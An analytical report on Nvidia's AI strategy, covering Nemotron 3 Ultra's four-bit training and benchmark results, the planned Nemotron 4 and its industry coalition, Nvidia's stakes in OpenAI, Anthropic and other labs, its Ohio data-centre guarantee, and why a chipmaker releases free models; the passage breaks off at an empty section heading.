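Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, which is very coarse for a parameter that training has to adjust by tiny amounts. NVFP4 partly compensates by storing numbers in small blocks, each with its own scale factor, so blocks of tiny numbers and blocks of large ones can both use the full range. Nvidia also rounds some numbers up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. If training keeps producing an adjustment of 0.3 and the only choices are 0 and 1, ordinary rounding gives 0 every time, while random rounding gives 1 about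 three times in ten, for an average of 0.3. Nvidia kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including its last 16 layers, in higher precision.

Four-bit arithmetic speeds up training. On a GB300, peak four-bit throughput is three times the eight-bit figure, according to Nvidia's report on the model family, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). The gain in training is smaller because some of the model stays in higher precision and GPUs also spend time moving data. Nvidia also ran at least part of Ultra's training on the older GB200, where four-bit arithmetic has less of an advantage.

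To measure how much the four-bit numbers reduced quality, the engineers took copies of Ultra at three points in the run and trained each one a little further in 16 bits. The prediction error fell by less than 0.4% on average. That small difference is good advertising for Nvidia's newest chips, which can do arithmetic in four bits. Older Nvidia GPUs can load the same four-bit file and save memory, but they must do the arithmetic in a larger format. Nvidia also publishes a 16-bit version, which other companies' chips can run.

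### What Nvidia releases

Nvidia released Ultra on 4 June 2026 under the OpenMDW-1.1 licence, according to its model card, NVIDIA's *nemotron 3 ultra 550b a55b* (2026). This permissive licence from the Linux Foundation allows commercial use and puts no restrictions on what people do with the model's output. Nano and Super are still under an older licence that Nvidia wrote.

Besides the weights, Nvidia publishes a version of the model from before the later stages of training, the training recipes, the model it used to grade Ultra's chat answers, and 55 of the practice environments it uses for reinforcement learning. It has also published about 50 million examples from the later stages of training, mostly under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Reflection, by contrast, kept Beam's training data private.

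The data for the main training run is much less open. Nvidia offers more than 10 trillion tokens of it, but only to people who apply and accept a separate agreement. They may use the data only to train their own models and may not pass it on. Nvidia can end the agreement on 30 days' notice, after which recipients have 14 days to delete every copy. A university that built a public dataset on this material would be breaking the agreement.

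Nvidia calls the models "truly open source" on its product page but correctly advises against the term on its reference page. Still, few developers at this scale release as much.

### How good Ultra is

Nvidia ran most of the published tests of Ultra itself. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares the model with six other open-weight models, and the table shows some of the results for Ultra and three of the others. SWE-Bench Verified tests models on real software bugs, GDPval on professional office tasks, and BrowseComp on finding obscure facts on the web. PinchBench tests how well a model runs a personal agent. The last two rows come from a test of factual knowledge. "Accuracy" is the share of questions a model gets right, and "non-hallucination" measures how often it admits that it does not know instead of making up an answer.

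| | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax 2.7 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 550bn | 1,000bn | 230bn | 284bn |
| Active parameters | 55bn | 32bn | 10bn | 13bn |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 70.7 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 73.5 |
| GDPval | 46.7 | 50.4 | 47.6 | 50.2 |
| BrowseComp | 44.4 | 61.3 | 54.1 | 46.9 |
| PinchBench | 90.0 | 90.2 | 77.6 | 91.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 24.1 | 35.5 | 20.5 | 39.9 |
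| Non-hallucination | 78.7 | 67.1 | 74.4 | 2.8 |

Nvidia's description of Ultra's accuracy as on par with other leading open models is generous. Ultra scored lowest of the seven models compared on SWE-Bench Verified and second lowest on GDPval and BrowseComp, despite having several times as many active parameters as some of the others. It did better on PinchBench, which matters because Nvidia ran that test only once, after finishing the model, so it could not have tuned Ultra to it. Ultra was also the most likely of the seven to respond that it did not know an answer, after training that specifically rewarded this.

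Ultra has a clear lead in speed. When generating long answers, it produced 4.8 times as much text per GPU as Kimi K2.6 and 5.9 times as much as GLM 5.1, but only 1.6 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Kimi and GLM both have fewer active parameters, so most of the advantage probably comes from the Mamba layers, which use little memory and so let one GPU serve more users at once. Some of it may come from the software, because Nvidia ran Ultra on its own inference program and the other models on vLLM, a general-purpose one.

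DeepLearning.AI reached much the same verdict in *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, finding Ultra far faster than its competitors and among the best American open models, but not in the top tier for performance. Reflection's Beam, released four months later, beat Ultra on most of the tests in Reflection's own comparison. Nvidia's table leaves out closed models. They are very likely far ahead of Ultra, since it trails Kimi K2.6 on most tests and Artificial Analysis ranks even Kimi's latest model below the best from Anthropic and OpenAI.

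### Nemotron 4

On 11 August 2026 the news site The Information, citing people working on the project, reported that Nvidia was building a much larger model. Reuters relayed the story in *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). The biggest version would have about a trillion parameters or more, nearly twice as many as Ultra. It could be ready in late autumn at the earliest, according to 박's *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발* (2026), and Nvidia wanted it to match the best open models, not the best closed ones.

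Accounts of the report differ on how far the work had got. 박 wrote that the final training run had not begun, while 钛媒体's *英伟达研发万亿参数开源模型Nemotron 4，目标比肩全球顶尖开源模型* said only that it was unfinished. Late autumn was optimistic, as NVIDIA announced on 1 December that the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027. The widely reported launch at its Washington conference was therefore only a preview. Ultra and Lightning versions will follow.

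Nvidia has therefore confirmed the family but not the trillion-parameter figure, which presumably refers to the future Ultra. A trillion would no longer be exceptional, as Kimi K3 already has 2.8 trillion. Nvidia again mainly promises speed for Super. It expects the model to generate text up to five times faster with "frontier accuracy", but outsiders can test the accuracy only when they have the weights.

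### The Nemotron Coalition

Nvidia is building Nemotron 4 with help from other companies. On 16 March 2026 it launched the Nemotron Coalition with eight of them (NVIDIA, 2026): Reflection, Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, the coding-tool maker Cursor, the agent-software company LangChain, the AI search company Perplexity and the Indian developer Sarvam. The coalition's first project is a base model, which is a model that has been through only the main training run. Mistral and Nvidia are developing it together on Nvidia's cloud service, and Nemotron 4 will build on it.

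The other members are expected to help with the later training. Cursor, for example, offered test data and a list of what programmers need from a model. LangChain offered to build the software that lets the model act as an agent. Nvidia expected something much vaguer from Reflection, its work on "dependable open systems". Members are not obliged to do any of this, as Nvidia's wording is that they "may contribute".

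According to 박, the startup Prime Intellect supplied 300,000 simulated environments for Nemotron 4, and the coding company Cognition was in talks to supply programming data. IT之家 reported that by December the Nemotron partners also included Databricks, CrowdStrike and two other security companies.

In return, members get a base model they can adapt for their own products. Nvidia has promised to release the model openly, so others can adapt it too, but members have the advantage of influencing its training. If Cursor's tests shape the training, the finished model should suit Cursor's customers better. Members also avoid the cost of building a base model themselves, which Briski described as "a major investment most organizations can't make alone", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

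The launch announcement left open who would own the shared model. Once the weights are public under a permissive licence, ownership matters less than who chooses what to release and who keeps the unpublished data and code. Nvidia supplies the computing power and puts its brand on the finished family of models, and it applied for US trademarks on "Nemotron" in June. The other members seem very unlikely to overrule it.

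### What Nvidia spends

In March 2026 several outlets reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* attributed the figure to a financial filing and said Nvidia executives had confirmed the plans to Wired. *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, from a smaller site, described the same sum as spending on cloud computing for internal research and development.

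The second description fits the filings better. Nvidia's annual report, as 박 summarises it, lists about $27 billion of commitments to rent cloud services at the end of January 2026, under contracts that run into the 2032 financial year and beyond. By August the figure was $28 billion, about three times that of a year earlier, according to 钛媒体. Nvidia uses the rented computers for AI research in general, including models for robots, cars and biology, so its spending on Nemotron could be well below what the headlines suggested. It could also be above that, because the total leaves out salaries and the computers Nvidia owns.

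Much of this rent goes to companies that bought the GPUs from Nvidia. The arrangement resembles circular financing, except that Nvidia gets to use the machines in return. Nvidia can easily afford the rent, since $27 billion is less than six weeks' profit at the October-quarter rate.

Ultra's main training run probably accounts for very little of the money. Training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens, so Ultra's run was about twice the size of Beam's and would take about 6.4 million GPU-hours on the same machines. At $5 per GPU-hour, that is $32 million. Model developers use most of their computing for experiments, failed runs, reinforcement learning and generating data, and Nvidia would need many experiments to catch up with the best open models.

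### What Nvidia still lacked

At its March conference Nvidia predicted that Ultra would be "the best base model the world's ever created", according to The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia*. In Nvidia's tests, Ultra's base version beat those of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM by a wide margin on the harder questions in mathematics and general knowledge, though Kimi's did better on school-level maths. But these competitors were older models, and Nvidia had trained Ultra on large numbers of artificial questions modelled on the practice sections of public tests. In a trial on another Nemotron model, training on such questions raised the score on a graduate-level science test from 31% to 42%.

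Even allowing for that, Ultra started from a strong base and ended up behind the best Chinese models. This suggests Nvidia's main weakness was in the later stages of training, where a model learns to do long tasks through reinforcement learning and imitation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* provides a fair amount of evidence for this. Nvidia trained more than ten specialist versions of the model, in fields such as software repair and web search, and used them to grade the main model's work token by token. The teams built the specialists separately with different data, and at first the main model learned poorly from some of them. A short round of extra training largely fixed this for office work and web search, but on Humanity's Last Exam the main model closed only 17% of the gap to its specialist teacher.

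The engineers listed better ways to organise this work but wrote that they had not tested them properly "due to time and resource constraints". They also describe startup failures in reinforcement learning jobs on 3,000 or more GPUs. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for Beam.

Nvidia had money and hardware experts, and its Hugging Face organisation has nearly 4,000 members. But it seems to have lacked a large group of people who had already trained a competitive agent, and software for running many experiments quickly. Poolside supplied some of both in August. Reflection's team would add experience of reinforcement learning on a larger scale.

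New staff would probably arrive too late to change much in Nemotron 4 Super, which is due within months. They could do more for the larger Nemotron 4 Ultra, if Nvidia has not finished training it when they start.

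## Nvidia's minority stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and other model developers

Nvidia also owns shares in many of the companies whose models compete with Nemotron. Its $30 billion investment in OpenAI is more than twice the price of Hugging Face. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier. The total includes shares in firms that finance data centres as well as in model developers.

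### What Nvidia owns

Nvidia names its larger holdings in listed companies in regular filings. A November 2025 filing showed $3.3 billion of shares in CoreWeave (Fortune, 2025). For private companies it publishes only totals, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much it has paid each developer. At the end of July 2026, Nvidia valued its shares in private companies at $47.9 billion, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier. It held another $47.7 billion in listed companies. Together these holdings made up about 30% of its total assets.

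The shares also affect Nvidia's reported profit. When a startup raises money at a higher valuation, Nvidia marks up the shares it already holds and counts the increase as income. Gains on listed and private shares made up about a sixth of its pre-tax profit in the six months to July ($23.7 billion of $141.4 billion). In the next quarter they came to only $1.8 billion, after a $1 billion loss on private holdings.

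Nvidia first bought a small stake in OpenAI in October 2024, for about $100 million. In September 2025, the two companies signed a nonbinding letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion. Nvidia would invest in stages as OpenAI brought at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity into operation, roughly the output of ten nuclear power plants. OpenAI would lease the chips, according to The Decoder.

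By December 2025 there was still no contract for Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI. Fortune (2025) quoted a warning in Nvidia's quarterly filing that there was "no assurance that any investment will be completed". Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the talks had broken down by the end of January 2026, after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns. Huang told reporters that weekend that the $100 billion "was never a commitment", Fortune (2026) reported.

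In late February Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's $110 billion funding round, alongside $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank, according to Tom's Hardware. Days later Huang said a $100 billion investment was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public (Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026)).

Nvidia may have paid the $30 billion in instalments. It added a total of $17.9 billion to its private shareholdings from February to April, net of any sales. At the end of July it still had $25 billion of conditional commitments to invest in model developers, data-centre financiers and other private companies, and it expected to pay $18 billion of that by January 2027.

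In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia systems, with an option to contract for up to a gigawatt. Anthropic's February 2026 funding round included part of Nvidia's money, but neither company disclosed how much. At that round's $380 billion valuation, the full $10 billion would buy about 2.6% of Anthropic.

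**xAI.** Nvidia invested in the $20 billion round that xAI, the developer of Grok, completed in January 2026. Press reports had put Nvidia's investment at up to $2 billion and described a separate company that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. SpaceX took over xAI the next month, so Nvidia's xAI shares became shares in SpaceX, which is also Reflection's landlord.

Nvidia joined Mistral's €1.7 billion round in September 2025 without disclosing its share. A few months earlier, Mistral had announced that it would install 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in France. In March 2026 Nvidia made what it called a significant investment in Thinking Machines, again without disclosing the amount. The startup agreed to deploy at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, a very large commitment for a company whose 2025 funding round raised $2 billion. Nvidia has also bought smaller stakes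 in other developers, including Cohere and Black Forest Labs.

| Developer | Date | Nvidia's commitment | Paid so far | Linked use of Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2025 | Up to $100 billion | Nothing; replaced in 2026 | At least 10 gigawatts |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | $30 billion | Some or all | 5 gigawatts |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | Up to $10 billion | Part, amount undisclosed | Up to 1 gigawatt |
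| xAI (now SpaceX) | January 2026 | Up to $2 billion, by press reports | Undisclosed | Chips for Colossus 2 |
| Mistral | September 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 18,000 chips, announced separately |
| Thinking Machines | March 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | At least 1 gigawatt |

None of these developers has announced a board seat for Nvidia, and any rights to inside information are private.

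### How the money comes back

OpenAI's February round is a good example of circular financing because the companies announced the investment and the chip capacity together. OpenAI committed to three gigawatts of dedicated capacity for inference and two gigawatts for training on Vera Rubin systems. The money could travel like this:

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $30 billion for new shares. This costs Nvidia no profit, because it exchanges cash for an asset of the same value.
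2. OpenAI uses the cash to rent computing from a cloud company.
3. The cloud company orders racks from Nvidia. It may borrow much of the price, which is easier when it can show lenders a long contract with OpenAI.
4. Nvidia delivers the racks and records the sale. At its usual margin, $30 billion of equipment costs about $7.5 billion to produce.

If all the money came back this way, Nvidia would have recovered its $30 billion, reported $30 billion of revenue, and acquired the OpenAI shares for the $7.5 billion it spent making the racks, before tax and overheads. The sale would be real, since a buyer would have paid for actual racks, but Nvidia would have provided the money.

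In practice, some of the rent pays for buildings, electricity and the cloud company's profit. OpenAI also needs far more than Nvidia's $30 billion. Press reports in July put the chips for a 10-gigawatt OpenAI site at about $350 billion, or $35 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the chips for five gigawatts would cost $175 billion, and Nvidia's investment would cover about a sixth of that. OpenAI has to get the rest from customers, lenders and other investors. Longport's *Rumors come true?* relayed that OpenAI planned to spend most of the new capital on Nvidia hardware, so much of Amazon's and SoftBank's money may also end up with Nvidia.

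Nvidia's agreements with neoclouds link its commitments more directly to its own sales. A neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent the capacity if nobody else does. The neocloud can take a better-paying customer at any time, which reduces what Nvidia owes, and in some cases Nvidia then gets a share of the revenue. These promises totaled $32 billion in October. They protect the neocloud from weak demand, so it can order more chips than it would otherwise risk buying.

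### Does this inflate demand?

James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a cynic could say "these guys are just generating their own demand". In a well-known precedent from the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their equipment. Sales looked excellent until the customers failed, and then the manufacturers lost both the loans and the orders.

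How Nvidia's investments affect its revenue depends on whether the chips would have sold anyway. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, investing in OpenAI mostly changes who gets the chips. If supply catches up with demand, some orders could depend entirely on Nvidia's investment, and revenue would then overstate what customers can afford on their own. Outsiders will have trouble telling when that happens, because the sales figures would look the same in both cases.

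Most of Nvidia's demand appears to come from companies it does not fund. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, estimated that the major AI labs would bring in about 15% of data-centre revenue in 2026, according to a headline summary accompanying EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Applied to the nine months to October, that is about $41 billion out of $272 billion. Even if Nvidia had paid for all those chips, it would still have sold $231 billion of equipment to other customers. But some of those customers are cloud companies that rent to the labs, and it is unclear how Kress's estimate accounts for them.

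The labs' share of Nvidia's business is also rising. In August, Kress expected it to be about a quarter in 2027, Fortune (2026) reported.

### How much Nvidia could lose

Kisner also criticizes Nvidia for being "double exposed". If spending on AI fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, and its shares in the buyers would also lose value.

If all the shares Nvidia held in July lost half their value, the loss would be roughly $48 billion, less than one quarter's profit. If data-centre sales fell by half, Nvidia would lose roughly $54 billion of revenue every quarter. The investments would make a slump worse, but most of the damage would come from lost chip sales.

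Nvidia would also have to deal with its suppliers. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July. It can cancel or reschedule some of these, though perhaps at a cost.

Kress has replied that the demand, the wider use of Nvidia's platform and the investment returns will be excellent and that "our risk is limited". She called the platform "fungible and durable", meaning that another customer can use the same equipment if one partner changes its plans. Huang made a related point in August, when he said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", whereas several were now growing in parallel (Nvidia).

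These are good answers to the worry that one lab might fail. If OpenAI cancelled an order, Anthropic or Meta would probably take the chips. They are much weaker answers to a general slump, because the labs depend on many of the same investors and lenders and might all cut back at once. Data centres could then sit empty even though any of the labs could use their chips.

### The OpenAI guarantee

On 27 July 2026, several outlets reported that Nvidia was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion for an OpenAI data-centre campus in Ohio. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, also described $350 billion of financing for the chips. The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) described the proposed guarantee as the third version of Nvidia's support for OpenAI in less than a year.

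On 17 August, Nvidia signed a guarantee capped at $105 billion. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, presented this as a large reduction, but much of the reduction reflects a smaller site. The guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts of computing, and Nvidia has an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more. If the earlier $250 billion figure covered both parts, a proportional guarantee for the first would have been about $132 billion. If Nvidia takes up the option on the same terms, its total exposure will be close to $200 billion.

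SoftBank-backed SB Energy will build and own the campus, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. Lenders want assurance that someone will pay if OpenAI cannot, since OpenAI is spending heavily and does not yet have a credit rating that satisfies them. Nvidia's guarantee makes the project safer to lend to, which should lower the interest rate. The guarantee ends if OpenAI gets a good enough rating.

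Accounts differ on what Nvidia has guaranteed. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) compares the guarantee to a car lease in which a third party promises that the car will still be worth a certain amount. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same rent, then try to sell the site. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, which OpenAI has agreed to repay.

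In its quarterly filing nine days later, Nvidia described the guarantee as covering defined portions of the lease and power payments. The two descriptions are compatible if those payments set the amount guaranteed and the attempts to re-let or sell determine how much of it Nvidia owes. Either way, Dina's headline is a little too reassuring, because although Nvidia does not have to pay the rent whenever OpenAI misses a month, it is exposed for two decades to the risk that OpenAI cannot pay.

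The risk builds up slowly because SB Energy will build the site in nine phases, and each guarantee generally starts only when the lease for that phase begins. The first phase should be ready between early 2028 and January 2029, and Nvidia had paid nothing by 25 October. The amount Nvidia guarantees for each phase falls over the lease. The full $105 billion is about 21 weeks of profit at the October-quarter rate, so Nvidia could survive paying it.

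The bigger problem is that OpenAI would be most likely to default in an AI slump, when SB Energy would struggle to find another tenant, Nvidia's own sales would be weak and its OpenAI shares might be worth very little. OpenAI's promise to repay would not help much if the company were insolvent.

In return, Nvidia gets a stake in SB Energy and a site that will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. If the July figure for chip financing covered the whole campus, the first part would need about $185 billion of chips. Nvidia's gross profit on them would be roughly $139 billion, more than the maximum payout. The deal looks good for Nvidia if OpenAI completes the site, but less good if Nvidia could have sold the same chips elsewhere without guaranteeing anything.

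By October, Nvidia's guarantees for all partners had reached $118 billion, up $9.5 billion in a quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes had earlier reported that Nvidia was considering credit support for a data centre that the cloud company Nscale is developing for Anthropic. Such support may or may not explain the increase.

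### Closed and open-weight developers

Most of Nvidia's known investment in model developers is in companies with closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic account for up to $40 billion, against $800 million for Reflection and $1 billion for Poolside. Including Nvidia's undisclosed stakes in Mistral and Thinking Machines would narrow the gap, but probably not by much, since Mistral's whole round was €1.7 billion.

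Most of the money Nvidia has invested in model developers has gone to closed ones, partly because those companies are larger. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the February round, nearly 30 times Reflection's $25 billion. An investor buying the same percentage of every developer would also put most of its money into the closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic also have large revenues, so they can spend far more on computing than Nvidia invests in them.

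Nvidia's stakes in closed developers do not give it rights to their models. It would need a separate licence to use Claude's weights or Anthropic's training methods, whereas it can use open-weight models without owning shares in their developers.

### What influence the shares buy

Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 3.5%. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, whose stake was worth over $180 billion after the same round, appoints the company's board. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors. Nvidia's votes would rarely decide anything at either company, and it could not direct their research or force them to release a model's weights.

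Nvidia's investments have not secured commitments to use only its chips either. Two weeks after signing the $100 billion letter of intent, OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Nvidia probably gets more influence from deciding how many chips each lab receives and when than from its investments. The Ohio guarantee, unlike its shares, also gives Nvidia a contractual limit on which chips the site can use.

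Huang defends the investments in similar terms. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 he pointed to the importance of Nvidia's chips powering all the leading models and listed the labs it supplied: "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI".

The stakes are therefore much better evidence that Nvidia wants to finance chip demand and profit from the labs' growth than that it wants to own their models. They do not rule out an interest in ownership, because buying a lab outright may have been impractical. At OpenAI's February valuation, the company would have cost more than a fifth of Nvidia's November market value, and regulators would very likely have objected. But Nvidia could have asked for a licence to some of OpenAI's technology, as it did with Poolside, and the terms it announced instead concerned gigawatts of computing capacity.

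## Why a chipmaker would pay for models that are given away

Nvidia can profit from its shares in OpenAI and Anthropic without handling a model itself. Its spending on Nemotron, Poolside's software and possibly Reflection is harder to explain, because Nvidia lets competitors download the resulting models for free. Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice-presidents who lead the Nemotron work, gave two reasons in January 2026. Nvidia has to build models to know which chips to design, and it can sell more chips whenever AI grows. He denied that charity was a motive, saying "This is actually a business decision" in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*.

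Outsiders have suggested other motives that Nvidia has not confirmed. It may want many small customers so that it depends less on a few large ones, or an American alternative to Chinese models tuned for Huawei's chips. It may also want a use for its own chips if demand falls.

### Cheaper models and chip demand

AI models are a **complement** to chips, a product that makes another more useful. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other tends to rise. Google gives Android to phone makers for a similar reason, since more smartphones bring more searches and advertising. In an interview with ByteByteGo, Catanzaro said that every team building its own AI on an open model could become a customer for computing.

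As a hypothetical example, suppose a company pays $1.00 to have a closed model do a task, with $0.40 going to computing and $0.60 to the developer. Then someone publishes the weights of an equally good model. Any cloud company can run it, and competition pushes the price down to $0.50, with $0.40 still going to computing and $0.10 to the cloud company.

The effect on use depends on the **elasticity** of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If elasticity is constant, a price cut multiplies use by (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity. At an elasticity of 1.5, halving the price multiplies use by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. For every task customers used to buy, computing spending then rises from $0.40 to about $1.13. At an elasticity of 0.5, use is multiplied by only about 1.4, and computing spending rises to about $0.57.

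Spending on computing rises in both cases because each task still needs $0.40 of computing. But open-weight models may well need less. Reflection trained Beam to use few tokens, and Nvidia designed Nemotron 3 Ultra to produce more text per GPU. If the free model needed half the computing and the cloud company passed on the saving, the price would fall to $0.30.

| Invented example | Price per task | Computing per task | Computing spending, elasticity 1.5 | Computing spending, elasticity 0.5 |
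|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | $1.00 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Free weights | $0.50 | $0.40 | $1.13 | $0.57 |
| Free weights, half the computing | $0.30 | $0.20 | $1.22 | $0.37 |

The efficient model leads to even higher chip sales than the ordinary free one if demand is elastic, but to slightly lower sales than the closed model if demand is inelastic.

Users may also spend the savings on harder work, since, as Catanzaro pointed out, a faster model can work on a problem for longer at the same cost. Faster text generation does not always speed up a whole job by much. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans $7 Billion Poolside Deal* relays a comparison in which the small Nemotron 3.5 Lightning generated text about four times as fast as similar models but improved performance on agent tasks by only about 30%.

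The real elasticity is unknown. On 17 November, Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that weekly use of OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among many companies' models, had grown 35-fold in a year, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026). She cited this as evidence that open models speed up the adoption of AI. The growth is weak evidence of how price affects use, because models also improved during the year, agents use far more tokens than chatbots do, and some customers probably moved to OpenRouter from other services.

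Free models could also hurt the large labs, which buy or rent a lot of chips. In the example with unchanged computing, the closed developer loses its whole $0.60 if every customer switches. At an elasticity of 1.5, computing spending rises by $0.73, so total chip demand would rise even if the developer had been spending all of the $0.60 on chips to train new models. At an elasticity of 0.5, computing spending rises by only about $0.17, so total chip demand would fall if the developer had been spending more than about 28% of the $0.60 on those chips.

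Many customers would stay with the closed labs because their best models are still well ahead. That would limit both the harm to the labs and the extra demand created by cheaper models. Any harm to the labs would matter more to Nvidia next year, when Kress expects them to make up a larger share of its sales.

The extra computing does not have to run on Nvidia's chips, either. Catanzaro compares the open models to CUDA, which Nvidia promoted to universities for years before it paid off. As a graduate student at Berkeley in 2006, he moved part of a machine-learning program to CUDA in about 15 minutes, and it ran some 200 times faster than his ordinary code. He has worked with Nvidia's tools ever since. But unlike CUDA, which required an Nvidia GPU, Nemotron can also run on AMD's GPUs.

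Nvidia can still make its chips the easiest choice, for instance with its own four-bit format. If it kept 60% of the computing, down from 80% before free weights arrived, its part of the spending in the example would rise from $0.32 to $0.68 at the higher elasticity, but only to $0.34 at the lower one. The complement argument is therefore sound if demand is elastic, which seems quite likely while companies are still finding new uses for AI. It would be much weaker in a mature market.

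### What chip designers learn from models

Catanzaro says Nemotron's first job is to help with chip design. A GPU speeds up a narrow range of work, so its designers have to guess years ahead what that work will look like. For example, they must decide how many bits each number needs and how fast the links between GPUs should be. A mixture-of-experts model constantly sends tokens between chips, so a shift towards such models makes those links more important.

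Nvidia can learn only a limited amount by asking its customers. Catanzaro cited Meta as a customer that tries to help but is limited in what it can share, because these findings are expensive to produce. Nvidia's Kari Briski told Big Technology that training and running models also informs the design of storage and networking.

Four-bit training is the best-documented case of Nvidia designing chips and models together, which the company calls "extreme co-design" in *Nemotron's Open Secret*. But it only partly supports Catanzaro's argument, because the chip shaped the model first. ByteByteGo reports that Nvidia trained in four bits because it knew Blackwell would have fast four-bit hardware. The training run then showed the designers that the hardware was good enough for serious work.

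Catanzaro's other example is a hardware feature that he thinks developers use too little. Nvidia's GPUs since the Ampere generation of 2020 can skip some multiplications by zero, which in principle saves time. A company with its own large models can find out whether the feature is badly designed or whether developers need a better method for using it.

This motive explains why Nvidia has more than 500 technical staff working on Nemotron. It explains less well why Nvidia publishes the results, since its engineers could learn most of the same lessons from private models. Catanzaro answers that a team can easily fool itself about a model that nobody else uses. That is reasonable, but Nvidia probably releases the models for free mainly because it hopes to sell more chips.

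### Small customers and spare chips

The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that thousands of companies running their own models would buy far more chips than five companies selling access to closed ones. This is plausible because a large provider can fill a GPU with requests from customers around the world, while one company's GPU may sit idle all night. A company whose GPUs are busy 20% of the time instead of 60% needs three times as many for the same work. But paying for the extra GPUs uses up some of the company's savings from free weights.

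More users would not necessarily make Nvidia less dependent on its largest buyers. A hospital that fine-tunes Nemotron will probably rent its GPUs, perhaps from Microsoft or Google, so the same few companies would still be buying the hardware. Sales to smaller neoclouds or companies with their own servers would do more to reduce that dependence. Kress has said that Nvidia wants every country, company and industry to build its own AI, but she did not present this as a way to depend less on large customers.

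The idea that Nvidia could use its own unsold chips is weaker still. Digital Citizen relays it but labels it as interpretation, not an announced strategy. Nvidia earns nothing by selling a chip to itself, and free models would bring in little money to pay for the electricity.

The quantities are also far too large. Digital Citizen reports a price of about $8 million for a Vera Rubin rack in 2027. At that price, if data-centre sales fell 10% short of the October quarter's $107.6 billion, Nvidia would have some 1,350 racks left over, with about 97,000 GPUs. That is nine times as many as Reflection used for Beam's reinforcement learning, and Nvidia would have to find room for another batch every quarter if the shortfall continued.

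A narrower version of the idea makes more sense. If Nvidia ever had to keep its promises to rent neoclouds' unused capacity, its model teams could at least use the machines.

### An American alternative to Chinese models

Huawei is a worry because developers tune models for the chips they have. Reflection changed the design of Beam to suit Blackwell, and a Chinese developer working on Huawei's Ascend chips would make similar choices. If those models became the most popular in the world, customers outside China would have a reason to try Huawei's hardware. GLM 5.3 already comes with instructions for Ascend.

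Nvidia has publicly argued that the United States should loosen export controls on chips so that China stays dependent on American technology, according to Semafor. A natural inference is that Nvidia may fund American models for the same reason.

Chinese models are probably good for Nvidia in the United States currently. An American company that downloads one will most likely run it on Nvidia's chips, so it complements them as much as Nemotron does, and Nvidia pays nothing to develop it. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Chinese models probably account for much of the growth that Kress cited to investors. She called Nemotron the most widely used American open model on OpenRouter.

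The Huawei argument is stronger for countries that might buy whole data centres from China. American models would also partly protect Nvidia if the US government restricted Chinese ones, because some of the chip demand that comes with Chinese models would disappear unless customers had another cheap model to use.

### Washington and the open letter

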